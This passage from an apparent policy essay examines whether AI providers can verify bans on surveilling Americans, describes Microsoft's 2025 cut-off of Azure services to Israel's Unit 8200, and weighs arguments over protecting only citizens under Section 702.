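NSA analysts can look at a selector's history and other intelligence, they examine one target at a time, and lawyers check their work. Their conclusion about the user's status is still a judgement, and agencies rely on presumptions when they don't know whether a search term belongs to a U.S. person. A classifier that sees a few paragraphs of text can hardly do better. OpenAI says its system will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but it doesn't explain how the classifiers would recognise an American.

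Staff with clearance could ask where the messages came from. If the agency had labelled each file with its source, the target's presumed status and the legal authority for collecting it, staff could check that the labels allowed the use, but they would be relying on the customer's labels. To check whether the labels were accurate, they would need access to the agency's records and would then be doing much the same job as its auditors.

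A better detector would also create a new risk, because software that finds Americans' messages in order to discard them can just as easily be used to collect them. Surveillance law already has to separate these uses. ODNI's counts leave out search terms that keep Americans' information out of the results, while the March 2026 court opinion treats a filter that looks for Americans as a search. A provider that built such a detector for the Pentagon would need to make sure only its own monitoring staff could use the output.

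A ban on mass surveillance of anyone would be easier to check than a ban on surveilling Americans. A provider can judge the scale of surveillance from the number of files, the hours of computing and the repeated questions about different people, without knowing their nationality.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft enforced a ban of this broader kind against the Israeli army's Unit 8200. That August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Some of the recordings were in data centres in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company ordered an outside review.

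On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI subscriptions for one unit of the ministry. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued, and Smith said the decision would not affect the company's cybersecurity services to Israel and other countries in the region.

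The review relied on Microsoft's own business records and correspondence and did not read the ministry's files, because the company promises customers privacy. Those records were enough to support a decision once reporters had explained what to look for, but Microsoft's routine monitoring had apparently not flagged the problem. After an earlier review, the company had said in May that it found no evidence that the army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but noted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

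Microsoft could switch off parts of the service because it hosted them, but it could not make the unit stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Losing a supplier may still have delayed the unit and cost it money, but there is no public measure of either.

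The terms protected people whom a rule modelled on the OpenAI contract would have missed, since the Palestinians were not citizens of the country watching them. The differences are easiest to see by comparing four people:

| Person | Can an agency target them under Section 702? | Does OpenAI's March wording cover them? | Do Microsoft's terms cover them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | No | Yes | Yes, against mass surveillance |
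| American tourist in Marseille | No | Unclear | Yes, against mass surveillance |
| Brazilian student in Boston | No, while he is there | No | Yes, against mass surveillance |
| French citizen in Marseille | Yes, for foreign intelligence | No | Yes, against mass surveillance |

Microsoft's rule covers more people but doesn't protect any of them from being watched individually. It also leaves the company to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance and who counts as a civilian.

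### Whether to protect only citizens

Many people think a state may protect its own citizens more strictly than it protects foreigners. A government exists largely to serve the people who fund it and live under its laws, and it owes them duties it doesn't owe to everyone. It also has more power over them. The FBI can arrest a woman in Detroit, and a president could use her messages against political opponents, while a French citizen in Marseille has her own government to protect her.

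Foreign intelligence also requires monitoring foreigners. To learn of a planned attack, an agency often has to read messages from people who have committed no crime in its country and whom its courts could not easily investigate. Requiring probable cause for each of nearly 350,000 targets would make much of this work impossible, and other states would probably not limit their own surveillance in return.

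The opposing argument starts from privacy as a human right. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified, protects everyone, not just citizens, from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. The American government, however, has long held that the treaty doesn't bind it outside its own territory. Foreigners also can't vote out the officials who watch them. And a foreign state can do serious harm at a distance, as Israel's use of hacked cameras in Tehran showed.

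People disagree partly about what justifies the extra protection. If the reason is the state's power over the people it watches, citizenship is the wrong test. The student in Boston can be arrested or deported, and Palestinians in the West Bank live under the control of an army whose government they can't elect. On this argument, both should have strong protection from the state that controls them. The lawmaker's exemption for citizens would also look too narrow, because an immigration agency has great power over the visa applicants it wants to monitor. If the reason is a special duty to fellow citizens, limiting the extra protection to citizens makes more sense, but the state may still owe foreigners some protection.

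There are workable positions between the two. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that its foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of communications even when it monitors foreigners abroad. The court allowed such monitoring but required clearer limits and independent oversight, and it accepted that the rules could differ from those at home. The American order of 2022 takes a similar approach with weaker safeguards, so the question is often how much the protection of foreigners abroad should differ from protection at home.

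Citizens have their own reason to care about protection for foreigners. In 1975 Senator Frank Church, then leading an investigation of the intelligence agencies, warned that the government could turn the NSA's capabilities on Americans at any time. The training experiments strengthen that warning for AI, since a model improved for use on foreigners will usually work on citizens too. With no technical barrier, citizens depend on the rule and the people who enforce it.

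The record of Section 702 provides some evidence for both sides. The fall in FBI searches shows that rules can restrain an agency for several years. But in 2024 Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include drug trafficking, and the agencies could use the existing system for that purpose as soon as the court approved the procedures. A future Congress could loosen the rules on searching for Americans in the same way, and the agencies would not need to build anything new.
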